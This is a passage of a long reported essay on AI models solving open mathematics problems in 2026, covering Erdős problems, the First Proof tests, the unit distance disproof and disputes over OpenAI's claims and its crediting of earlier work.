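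So the solution was new but used an existing method, and an expert could probably have found it if asked the right question. Tao thought the faulty wording partly explained why the literature contained no answer. The lack of an earlier solution is therefore weak evidence that the problem was hard.

AI systems also solved problem 729 on 10 January and problem 401 the next day. Sothanaphan shows that small changes to the argument for 728 solve both.

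Problem 397, like 333, turned out to have been solved already. It concerns the numbers C(2m, m), which begin 2, 6, 20, 70. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of these numbers to be equal when no number appears in both. There are infinitely many, including 6 × 924 × C(98, 49) = 20 × 70 × C(100, 50). GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January, and Aristotle formalized it. It then emerged, as Liu notes, that the problem had been the third question on the first day of China's 2012 test for selecting its Olympiad team.

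A mathematician looking for research on central binomial coefficients, as these numbers are called, would have had little reason to read old exams for school students, but a model trained on Olympiad archives may well have seen a solution. The Lean proof could not show whether it had, because Lean checks only whether the argument is correct.

### Tao's wiki

Under the categories in Tao's wiki, AI solved problems 333 and 397 alone, and somebody found the literature afterwards. Problem 728 is harder to classify because Pomerance's paper used the same method but did not state the result, and whether that counts as "comparable" literature is partly a matter of judgement.

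*From Solvers to Research* counts about 80 literature-search entries, where AI helped somebody find existing work, as GPT-5 did in October. It also counts about 60 entries for AI working alone, where nobody has yet matched the argument to an older paper. This second number can fall if further searching turns up such papers. It also doesn't measure how many different ideas AI has had, because a single argument can settle several problems, as with 728, 729 and 401.

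### What Tao thought the January proofs showed

The Decoder summarizes several warnings about these results that Tao wrote in the wiki. Some Erdős problems are vastly harder than others, and mathematicians have never made a serious attempt at many of the easy ones. If AI solves a problem that has been open for fifty years, that doesn't mean mathematicians spent fifty years trying and failing to solve it.

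He also noticed a pattern among the solutions. The more of the work AI had done, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. Tao described a range of cases:

- AI working alone produced short proofs that mostly followed a standard technique.
- It also improved existing solutions, for instance by turning a partial one into a full one.
- When people and AI worked closely together, AI supplied crucial calculations or steps in moderately complicated and novel proofs.
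- In the most difficult papers, people did the main work by traditional means and used AI for tasks such as programming, references and pictures.

The Decoder adds Tao's explanation that this is partly a selection effect. Running an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems costs little, so such systems find the ones with easy answers.

On 17 January, Tao (2026) praised a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that was recording AI's failures on open problems as well as its successes. He put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", which would be about 6 to 13 of the just over 600 open problems. In *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, Buntz (2026) counted 11 problems marked as solved with AI involvement between Christmas and early February, which fits this estimate well. Tao thought nearly all such contributions were at the easy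 end of the difficulty range, and he saw no sign yet that a typical Erdős problem was within reach.

That was a judgement about the models of January 2026. Two later trials had slightly higher success rates, and one of them used much harder problems:

| Trial | Problems | New solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Google DeepMind agent, reported May 2026 | 353 with formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
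| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on problems open in August 2026 | 68 that Bloom chose for interest and difficulty | 2 | 3% |

The last row comes from Adamczewski and Bloom, who allowed each AI system $300 per problem. The other four systems they tested solved none. The 68 problems are much harder than the typical Erdős problem, so even two solutions go beyond what Tao saw in January. Bloom also told Epoch AI, the research group that ran the test, that by his rough estimate AI had solved three to five problems that hard by August 2026.

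Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore", he told Quanta Magazine.

For the first few months, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new results. This surprised Bloom, because several companies had stronger systems of their own. The January proofs that Weil began to cite publicly were therefore other people's work, done using OpenAI's product.

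### What Weil told other audiences

In the January interview, Weil had said that models were not yet ready for a game-changing discovery. On 29 January he appeared on the technology show TBPN. TBPN Digest's summary, *OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil on AI solving open math problems* (2026), which still gives his old job title, reports that he said GPT-5.2 was solving mathematical problems that humans had not solved. This was true of Erdős problem 728. He also suggested that AI might fit thirty years of scientific progress into five, and called it "100% likely" that laboratories would eventually have AI design experiments and robots carry them out.

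At Cisco's AI Summit on 3 February, Weil, who is a member of Cisco's board, changed the thirty years to 25. If science could move that fast, he said, "we will be sitting there in 2030" with the science and technology of 2050. The claim was conditional, but he offered evidence for it, which according to Buntz was the January Erdős problems. Buntz immediately contrasted this with Tao's description of the problems as the "lowest hanging fruit", which had simple proofs by fairly standard techniques.

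The Erdős problems were a poor basis for a forecast about science as a whole. A proof needs no laboratory, Aristotle could check this one within about a day, and few people had been waiting for the answer. Buntz also notes that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on competition-style questions but only 25% on open-ended research questions.

Weil was much more careful in a public lecture on 4 March at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Tao works. The lecture was part of a workshop that the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics held with OpenAI. In *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery*, Weil (2026) called the Erdős solutions "pretty low-hanging fruit" and agreed with Tao that such problems might have gone unsolved more for lack of attention than for lack of intelligence. He said that models could be overconfident and might, for example, base a proof on a lemma that someone must then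 look up to check that it exists and does what the model claims.

He asked the audience to imagine giving a model all 700 or so open Erdős problems. It might give up on 500 and claim to have solved 200. Perhaps 20 or 30 of those solutions would be right, and mathematicians would have to find the subtle errors in the other 170. In this example, the model is right about 15% of the time when it claims success. That figure is hypothetical, but OpenAI's January report had left out any figure of this kind.

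Even this modest example overstated what the model could do. Tao's rate would give 7 to 14 correct solutions out of 700. Google DeepMind had tried the experiment and got 13 useful answers, most of them already in print.

Weil also used the word "open" loosely again. He described First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians had published as a challenge to AI companies, and explained that the mathematicians had already solved all ten and kept the answers off the internet. A few minutes later he said that models could now "autonomously do five of 10 open research problems", although by his own account the problems had already been solved. This was a smaller fault than the one in October, because a model could not have looked these answers up.

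Weil's forecasts to mathematicians were as bold as those he made elsewhere. He now called it "very plausible" that people would be doing the science of 2050 in 2030. He said no model had yet solved anything like a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, but he didn't think it would necessarily take long. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival company, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with its model Claude. According to Liu, he released it as a Lean formalization of reportedly about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Weil's optimism about mathematics was well founded. His forecast for the whole of science has much less support, because scientists' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI are still far below fivefold.

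### The podcast and the missing October post

On 10 March, six days after the lecture, Weil recorded Accelerate Science Now's *EP 15* (2026), an episode of a podcast billed as a place for "innovators shaping policy, research, and industry". He said that models were "regularly solving open problems in math and physics", but didn't repeat that the Erdős problems had mostly been easy. Both descriptions are defensible, but someone who heard only the podcast would have got a more impressive picture of the models than the mathematicians in Los Angeles did.

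But he described how scientists use the model much as he had in January. Research with AI was "really a back and forth", he said, not a matter of typing in the right question and publishing the answer. He said he could not do nearly as much physics with GPT-5.4 as his colleague Alex Lupsasca could, because an expert knows what to ask and when to object. This was the closest he came to describing a sparring partner, though in his account it is the scientist who pushes back on the model's answers.

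Weil was thus fairly consistent about the models' limits when he discussed daily research, but much less so when he spoke about progress in general. Believing that today's model is unreliable doesn't strictly contradict believing that science will soon move five times as fast. But anyone who uses today's results to support that forecast, as Weil did at Cisco, should also mention how easy those results were.

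In his March lecture, Weil began the story of AI and the Erdős problems with the November paper and problem 848, which Sawhney and Sellke had solved "in tandem with AI". He recalled that the reaction at the time had been "oh my god we solved an Erdős problem". He then described the rush of solutions that winter, some of which, he said, were already in the literature. He did not mention the ten solutions recovered from the literature in October or his post calling them new.

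On the podcast, Weil called AI "superhuman" at literature search, the word Bubeck had used in October, and said it could find an earlier result even if it was in another language or used different terms. Pommerenke's German paper and the solution to problem 339 fit this description. Weil's October post should have said this, but he didn't mention the post on the podcast.

### Prism

Weil's team also made a product, Prism, which OpenAI launched on 27 January. It was a free editor for LaTeX, the language in which mathematicians and physicists typeset their papers, and had GPT-5.2 built in so that users no longer had to copy text between their paper and ChatGPT. Victor Powell, a former Meta employee, had developed it for about a year and a half under the name Crixet. Weil found it on a Reddit forum, spent some time working out who was behind it, and wrote to Powell out of the blue.

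In Latent Space's *Prism* (2026), a podcast from the day of the launch, Weil and Powell demonstrated Prism. It turned a photograph of a whiteboard diagram into LaTeX, with a small mistake, and wrote six pages of lecture notes on curved space. GPT-5.2 also suggested edits to the introduction of a paper by Lupsasca, and the presenter accepted them all with a joking "YOLO". Weil said such a tool could also expand a proof from bullet points, check whether references were real, or generate references on a topic. He said the time saved on typing could go back into science.

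A tool like Prism could make a weak paper as easy to produce as a good one. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background were posting papers of 100 or 200 pages in which AI had written the proof, the check and the text. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it", he said. Liu asks readers not to "produce piles of AI slop in areas you do not understand". Neither blames Prism, and people could already write such papers with ChatGPT. But in the demonstration GPT-5.2 also confirmed a calculation in Lupsasca's paper within minutes, and an author who can't judge such a confirmation may easily mistake it for a review. By March Weil himself was warning against the attitude in the joke, saying on the policy podcast that research was not something "you just yolo into a paper and publish without looking".

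Problem 728 shows the same ability used well. ChatGPT wrote much of Sothanaphan's explanation of the Lean proof, but he checked everything by hand, as carefully as he would check his own paper before submitting it to a journal. Tao found it more interesting that such texts had become easy to write and rewrite than that the problem had been solved. He noted that even one readable manuscript used to take a great deal of time. He thought the early AI versions of the 728 proof were "still somewhat clunky", but that after some revision the text came close to an acceptable standard for a research paper.

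### The end of OpenAI for Science

OpenAI has since closed Prism. Weil left the company on 17 April 2026, when it split OpenAI for Science, then seven and a half months old, among its other teams. His policy podcast came out on 29 April, with an introduction explaining that he had led the team "at the time of this recording".

OpenAI's announcement about the unit distance problem, a far more important Erdős problem than 728, followed on 20 May. Weil made neither that claim nor any of the company's later ones in mathematics.

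## First Proof and the unit distance problem: two results put to outside experts

OpenAI made two prominent claims about research mathematics in the first half of 2026. In February it announced which of its answers to a set of test questions were probably right, and outsiders later found a mistake. Before announcing the second result, a proof, in May, it asked mathematicians to check it privately.

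### Ten questions with hidden answers

The February test was called First Proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* that the organisers were frustrated with AI companies that claimed mathematical results without being open about how they got them.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents ten questions that eleven mathematicians chose from their own research. They had already answered each one in about five pages, but had not put the answers online. They published the questions on 5 February with the answers encrypted, and released the answers just over a week later. Models could search the web without limit, but there should have been no solutions there to find.

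Most of the questions are lemmas, the intermediate steps from which mathematicians build larger theorems. Problem 6, set by Daniel Spielman of Yale, concerns networks of points joined by links. If you write a number on each point, you can square the difference between the numbers at the two ends of each link, then add up the squares. A group of points is "ε-light" if the links inside it contribute at most a fraction ε of this total, whatever numbers you wrote. Spielman asked whether there is a positive constant c such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every network of n points contains an ε-light group of at least cεn points.

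The organisers first tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, without any follow-up prompts. The models got only problems 9 and 10 right. Problem 9 extends a theorem that the problem's author had helped publish in 2024. On problem 10, the models' answers used a faster method than the organisers had, but gave no source for it. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda writes that she became suspicious only because the two models' answers were so similar. She then found the main idea in an existing paper.

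ChatGPT's answer to Problem 1 had a different flaw. Martin Hairer, who set the problem, had once posted a rough sketch of a proof on his website, and ChatGPT cited it as if it were a detailed proof.

### Six probable solutions become five

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the company's first claim on X. The Sociable quotes him as writing that "at least six solutions (2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10)" had "a high chance of being correct". Going by the number in the post's link, he posted this at 03:43 Universal Time on 14 February, about four hours before OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems and probably before the organisers released their answers.

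In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, dated the same day, Howlett (2026) reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

Six days later the company published a statement, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It now believed that five attempts, at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably correct and that its attempt at problem 2 was wrong. It attributed the change to the organisers' commentary and to analysis by other mathematicians. (The Sociable has the two numbers in the wrong order, with five as the first claim and six as the update.)

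OpenAI didn't say where the error was, but the organisers' own tests show how a model can go wrong on this problem. Paul Nelson, who set it, asks whether a single function W works for every member of a certain infinite family. In some tests ChatGPT constructed a different W for each member, which is much easier and already well known. In its best attempt it chose a suitable W but relied on a "standard" result that is never true.

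One mistake in six doesn't discredit Pachocki's estimate. If each attempt had an 85% chance of being right, which most people would call high, we would expect about one in six to be wrong. His post was also much easier to test than Weil's in October, because he named the problems, expressed some doubt and said he was relying on expert feedback. When the claim failed, OpenAI published a correction on its website.

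### How much help did the model have?

OpenAI described its human supervision as "limited", but listed several kinds:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
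- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

The model was also still in training during the test. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start and appeared to solve at least three more as training continued.

Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) gives an example of the help. The prompt for problem 6 included a suggestion to try "a BSS barrier type argument" and a warning that the setup would need hard thought. BSS stands for Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, who invented the method, and Spielman had set the problem. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, calls this a very specific hint. The model may have already tried this strategy, in which case people contributed only the judgment that it was worth pursuing. That is still mathematical help, since deciding which approach to continue is a large part of solving such a problem.

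Pachocki called the effort a "chaotic side-sprint" and admitted that its methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". The rules of First Proof disallowed human mathematical input. The mathematician Michael Harris, introducing Kolda's essay on his blog, wrote that OpenAI's suggestions were "strictly against the rules". The organisers later said that they had not enforced any rules in this first round, but they had asked participants to share complete transcripts. OpenAI instead published examples that "aim to simulate" its exchanges with the model, so outsiders couldn't measure how much its suggestions had mattered.

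### The verdict of the organisers and referees

Nobody formally graded OpenAI's February answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) has a table comparing the first two rounds, which lists the autonomy of the first-round systems as "not verified" and the standard of correctness as "informal community consensus".

By mid-March, the consensus was that OpenAI's five remaining proofs still appeared to be correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to have solved six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them. Google said it had used no human intervention. Together, the two companies had at least partially solved as many as eight problems. Other groups, using public models, had solved three.

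Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said the team was "quite impressed". Daniel Litt had expected less, but complained that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves on ten new problems and turned down offers to test the companies' internal models. Two or three specialists refereed each answer without knowing which system had produced it. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with Bubeck as its contact and a prompt written by Sawhney, who had joined the company. Five of the model's ten answers passed, at a total cost of $117. The best system was a program built by academics that made repeated calls to the same model and a few others. Six of its answers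 passed, at a total cost of $3,186.

The referees also judged scholarship and found missing or faulty references in nine of ChatGPT's ten answers. Its answer to problem 2 of this round followed Richard Schwartz's recent proof of a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands, but cited his paper only as background to another part of the argument. The answer still passed because it was mathematically correct and the organisers' rules did not allow a proof to fail for poor citation alone.

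First Proof (2026) reported that by October the newer GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of ten new problems for $36, but the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its answers. Citation of earlier work had improved since June, but answers were still correct more often than they were adequately cited.

### The unit distance problem

OpenAI made its larger claim on 20 May, about a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A large square grid gives about 2n pairs.

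Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point in the middle of the grid has 12 others at distance 1. You can reach four of them by going five steps along a row or column, and eight by going three steps in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². A large enough grid of this kind has nearly 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√1105, a point in the middle has 32 others at distance 1, and a large enough grid has nearly 16n pairs.

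Erdős adjusted the spacing to suit n and obtained about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, so the maximum would be n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is much higher.

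OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof didn't give a value for δ. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The improvement is in how fast the number of pairs grows when there are enough points. For a million points, n^1.014 is only about 1.2 million, fewer than an ordinary square grid provides. But a fixed extra exponent, however small, eventually overtakes one that shrinks to zero as n grows.

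### Replacing the Gaussian integers

The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Each grid point corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. On the grid with spacing 1/5, one step of length 1 is (3 + 4i)/5. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives this step.

Other primes that split into two mirror-image factors give more steps, and multiplying steps together gives still more. But each prime splits into only one such pair, so Erdős needed more and larger primes, which require finer grids and many more points.

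The model used larger number systems, called number fields, in which one prime can split into many pairs. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof that needs only a single prime, such as 101. In a suitable field of degree 2f, 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs. You can make a separate choice for each pair, so the number of possible steps grows exponentially with f. Some combinations don't produce a usable step, but the proof shows that enough do.

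The numbers in such a field form a lattice, or regular grid, in a space with f complex coordinates. The proof takes the lattice points inside a box and keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. In the fields the proof uses, a step of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Such a step moves a point only a short way in every direction, so enough of the steps end inside the box.

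Suppose this produces n points, with n at most B^f, and the points average at least A^f partners each, where A and B are fixed and A is greater than 1. The average number of partners per point is then at least n^δ, with δ = log A / log B. For example, if A were 1.1 and B were 1,000, δ would be about 0.014.

A and B must stay fixed while f grows, so the proof needs an infinite sequence of larger and larger fields whose lattices don't become too sparse. In work unrelated to distances between points in a plane, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build such sequences, known as infinite class field towers.

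With the simplest choices, the simplified proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's value is far larger, and others soon tried to improve on it. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (June 2026), whose author says he is not a specialist in the field, treats the choice of fields and primes as a computer optimization problem.

### What OpenAI published with the proof

OpenAI released the proof, an abridged version of the model's chain of thought (the text it generates while working) and a link to the companion paper. The paper's nine authors include Sawin, Litt, Timothy Gowers, Noga Alon and Bloom, who had corrected Weil in October. OpenAI had approached the experts privately to verify the proof. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, they then wrote their comments without the company's direct involvement.

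This time "open" meant that the problem was unsolved. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof, and Bloom had put the problem on a "Top 10" list in April to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on some of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

The outside check gave strong evidence that the proof was correct, but weaker evidence of how the model had produced it. Litt, who knows the theory of class field towers, quickly convinced himself that the argument worked, and the simplified proof takes only a few pages. Alon and colleagues say in a footnote that an internal model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But Scientific American reports that no outside expert saw the original output, so this account ultimately depends on OpenAI.

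The company also published a chart of how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing. It had tried the new model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but didn't say in the announcement how many there were or how many the model failed to solve. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard warns in the companion paper that readers can't learn anything from one success about the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

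### How original was it?

Gowers would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Arul Shankar wrote that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

Others gave more weight to the earlier work behind the proof. Alon and colleagues trace crucial ideas to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, to Golod and Shafarevich, and to Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. The new element was using fields of ever higher degree in a problem about points in a plane. Bubeck himself told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

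Bloom thinks nobody had used the existing tools because a mathematician would have had to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with other number fields and know the relevant theory. Sawin adds that in any one fixed field, the natural generalization gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so someone who tried a few fields would see no sign that a larger one might help.

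Wood believes that the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. Her thought experiment gives them a large advantage, because they would already know to look for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one, using fields of bounded degree, and failed. He had considered letting the degree increase but found the prospect "very scary". He warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was.

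Gowers tries to measure the difficulty by asking how many hints an expert would need. The first would be to look for a counterexample, the second to generalize Erdős's construction, and a third, suggested by Sawin, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses that this list is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed a longer one. When Bubeck first told him about the result, Gowers mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea.

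Bloom likewise gives only "a moderated yes" when he asks whether the result improves our understanding of discrete geometry. The result shows that number theory matters more there than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

The most serious criticism concerns credit. Wood writes that the AI's paper did not properly reference closely related ideas. She told Scientific American that it would be "professional malpractice" for a human author to know that work and leave it out. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. He asks whether mathematicians who post papers freely online have agreed to let AI companies build headline results on them. Unlike the October posts, OpenAI's announcement didn't present an old solution as new. OpenAI acknowledged that number theorists knew the underlying ideas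 well, but left the detailed credits to the companion paper.

### Marcus, Newport and the press

Marcus urged scepticism but wrote little about the proof himself. The detailed objections in his post come from an email by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport suspected that the model was very expensive to run and that OpenAI was partly advertising its power. He also argued that a generally brilliant model would have produced more lucrative results than a theorem. He compared AI to the software that lets architects design more daring buildings.

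The suspicion about marketing is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct or important. The argument from profits is weak. A company may choose mathematics for a demonstration because experts can check a proof within days, while showing that a model had transformed a business might take years.

Newport's account of how the proof came about also conflicts with others. He says that mathematicians identified the counterexample in a long transcript and rewrote it, but Alon and colleagues describe a proof that the model had already generated. He also says that Bloom had reviewed the full output, but according to Scientific American, outsiders saw only an edited chain of thought.

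Scientific American compared the result with "months of loudly reported but less impressive" advances, without mentioning Weil's deleted post. Bloom, who had to correct OpenAI in public in October after it announced a result, was one of the experts who explained this one to the public in May.

### "Autonomously" and "research partner"

OpenAI wrote that this was the first time AI had "solved autonomously" a prominent open problem central to a subfield. Later in the same announcement, it said that better reasoning could make AI "a stronger research partner" and that the future of research "still depends on human judgment".

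These statements are compatible if they refer to different stages of the work. By OpenAI's account, the model found the mathematical argument without help. People chose the problem, checked the proof, improved the exposition, found a simpler version and worked out what it meant for the field. "Autonomously" is therefore a fair description of how the proof was found, but it would be misleading if applied to the whole project. OpenAI could not make the same claim about its First Proof answers, because staff had suggested strategies.

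OpenAI was less careful in its claims about the future. It wrote that expertise "becomes more valuable, not less", and that people choose the problems and decide what to pursue next, but it offered no evidence that this division of labour would last. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions too.

OpenAI also chose flattering quotations. It quoted Bloom's "moderated yes" but ended the extract just before he explained why some geometers might be disappointed.

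### Had the models reached Weil's game-changing discovery?

Weil said in January that models were not yet ready for a game-changing discovery. He meant the models available then and expected them to improve, so the May result doesn't prove him wrong.

Whether the disproof counts as game-changing depends on the standard. It settled one of the best-known questions in combinatorial geometry. The same month, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which cites the companion paper, disproved another famous conjecture associated with Erdős. But the unit distance proof did not amount to reimagining a whole field, the "Einstein-level" achievement that Weil had said his team didn't need.

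In its January report, OpenAI judged that models could combine known methods but not invent a new kind of mathematics. The unit distance proof fits that judgment surprisingly well, but OpenAI had not anticipated how much combining known methods could achieve. Litt thought the model had been lucky to find a famous problem that could be solved this way, but guessed that there were more such problems than mathematicians had assumed.

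For people using OpenAI's public products, Weil's advice to treat answers as suggestions was still sound. In First Proof's second round, which began eight days after the announcement, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to prove a proposition by Larry Guth. It deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem that was essentially the same as the proposition, which it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the paper contains no such theorem.

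## The ten results of August 2026: the dispute over prior work

On Saturday 1 August 2026, just over ten weeks after the unit distance announcement, OpenAI released ten more results at once. They came from an internal version of Astra, the model that it later sold as GPT-6 Astra. The announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, lists them:

- a lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space
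- lower ceilings on the number of codewords in an error-correcting code
- the first known group that is not "sofic" (explained below)
- a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that a certain algebra always identifies the group behind it
- higher minimum counts of the steps needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers
- a proof that two players who share quantum entanglement, and can't be sure of winning a game once, have an exponentially shrinking chance of winning many copies of it together
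- a proof that finding even roughly the closest point of a high-dimensional grid is hard, which is relevant to cryptography
- Ehrhart's conjecture about the largest convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it
- Erdős problem 183, about unavoidable triangles in coloured networks
- Erdős problems 146 and 180, about networks that avoid given patterns

Thomas Bloom called the results "big news" and rated them above the unit distance proof, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

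OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript, which its staff had prepared with the same model, and a Lean proof of every result. None of the Lean files contains "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. OpenAI also released *How the Ideas Came Together*, a set of accounts reconstructed by a model that had read Astra's original chains of thought and the finished papers. OpenAI did not publish the original chains of thought.

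### Ten successes out of how many?

OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, based on its prices for its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about $200 per solution. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) misread the total as almost $2,000 "on each one" in his blog post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which borrows OpenAI's title.

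Willison immediately noticed that the figure leaves out the problems Astra failed to solve. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed that the team had tried "other major problems without success", according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Brown didn't say how many, but added that the team hadn't spent much on each problem.

There is a rumour about the number. On 2 September theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quoted a blog post that passed on "word on the math streets of SF". The word was that OpenAI had tried something like 500 problems. This is third-hand and rests on unnamed "inside sources". If it is true, Astra solved about 2% of the problems, and if a failure cost as much as an average success, the whole effort cost about $100,000. That would still be cheap. Tao had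 estimated a similar success rate in January, but for Erdős problems, many of which nobody had seriously studied. (OpenAI did disclose a number for a larger release in October, about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).)

Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for not having a control group. thezvi agreed that comparing with an older model would have been more responsible, but pointed out that it is easier to succeed once you know where to look. OpenAI had already removed the failures from the list Alpöge used.

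### The sentence that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI introduced the ten problems as having seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and usually for far longer. It removed this claim on Monday 3 August. Francesco Fournier-Facio (2026), a group theorist at Cambridge, gives the date in a footnote to *A torsion-free non-sofic group* and explains there that the claim was wrong.

The dispute became widely known through Scientific American's article *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, published on 6 August. The article reported that OpenAI had by then updated the announcement's language "to be more accurate". It quotes OpenAI as describing each result as an advance on a "long-standing open problem" of "substantial interest". The original announcement included "substantial interest" but not "long-standing open problem", so the second phrase is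 probably the replacement. It is safer because it describes only how long a question has been open, not what people have achieved in the meantime.

OpenAI seems to have made the change without a correction notice, since neither Fournier-Facio nor Scientific American mentions one. In February, the company had published a statement when one of its six First Proof claims failed.

### Sphere packing and a paper from 2016

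The misspelled name belonged to Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, who accuses OpenAI of using his work without credit in the result on packing balls.

In the early 2000s Dmitry Gorbachev and, independently, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found a way to prove upper limits on the share of d-dimensional space that equal, non-overlapping balls can fill. The method uses a function f that is never positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform f̂ (a description of f as a mixture of waves) is never negative. Every such function gives an upper limit for balls of diameter 1, and the limit is lower when f(0) is smaller relative to f̂(0).

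OpenAI's manuscript *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* proves how good the best such function is when d is large. The new ceiling shrinks like 2^(−0.6044d), whereas the previous general record, from 1978, shrinks like 2^(−0.5991d). In 1,000 dimensions, the new ceiling is about one-fortieth of the old one, ignoring factors that change more slowly. The proof also shows that no other choice of f can improve the exponent, as Cohn and four colleagues conjectured in 2020.

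Both halves of the proof use the Mellin transform. For a function g that depends only on the distance r from the origin, this is the integral of g(r) × r^(z−1) over all r, where z is a complex number. Taking the Fourier transform of g replaces z with d − z in its Mellin transform and multiplies the result by a known factor. The first half of the proof uses this symmetry to show that certain functions must have almost none of their weight near the origin, so the ceiling cannot go any lower. The second half uses the Mellin transform to build functions that reach the limit.

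Miller had applied the same tool to the same kind of function ten years earlier. In *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24* (2016), Cohn and Miller computed close approximations to the best functions in those two dimensions. They found unexplained patterns involving rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers) in the values of the functions' Mellin transforms.

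In his 3 August statement, *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) says he is "deeply impressed" by the new theorem but objects to a passage on the second page of *How the Ideas Came Together* that introduces the Mellin transform. He argues that OpenAI presents this step as the work's first innovation, although it "already appeared prominently" in his paper with Cohn.

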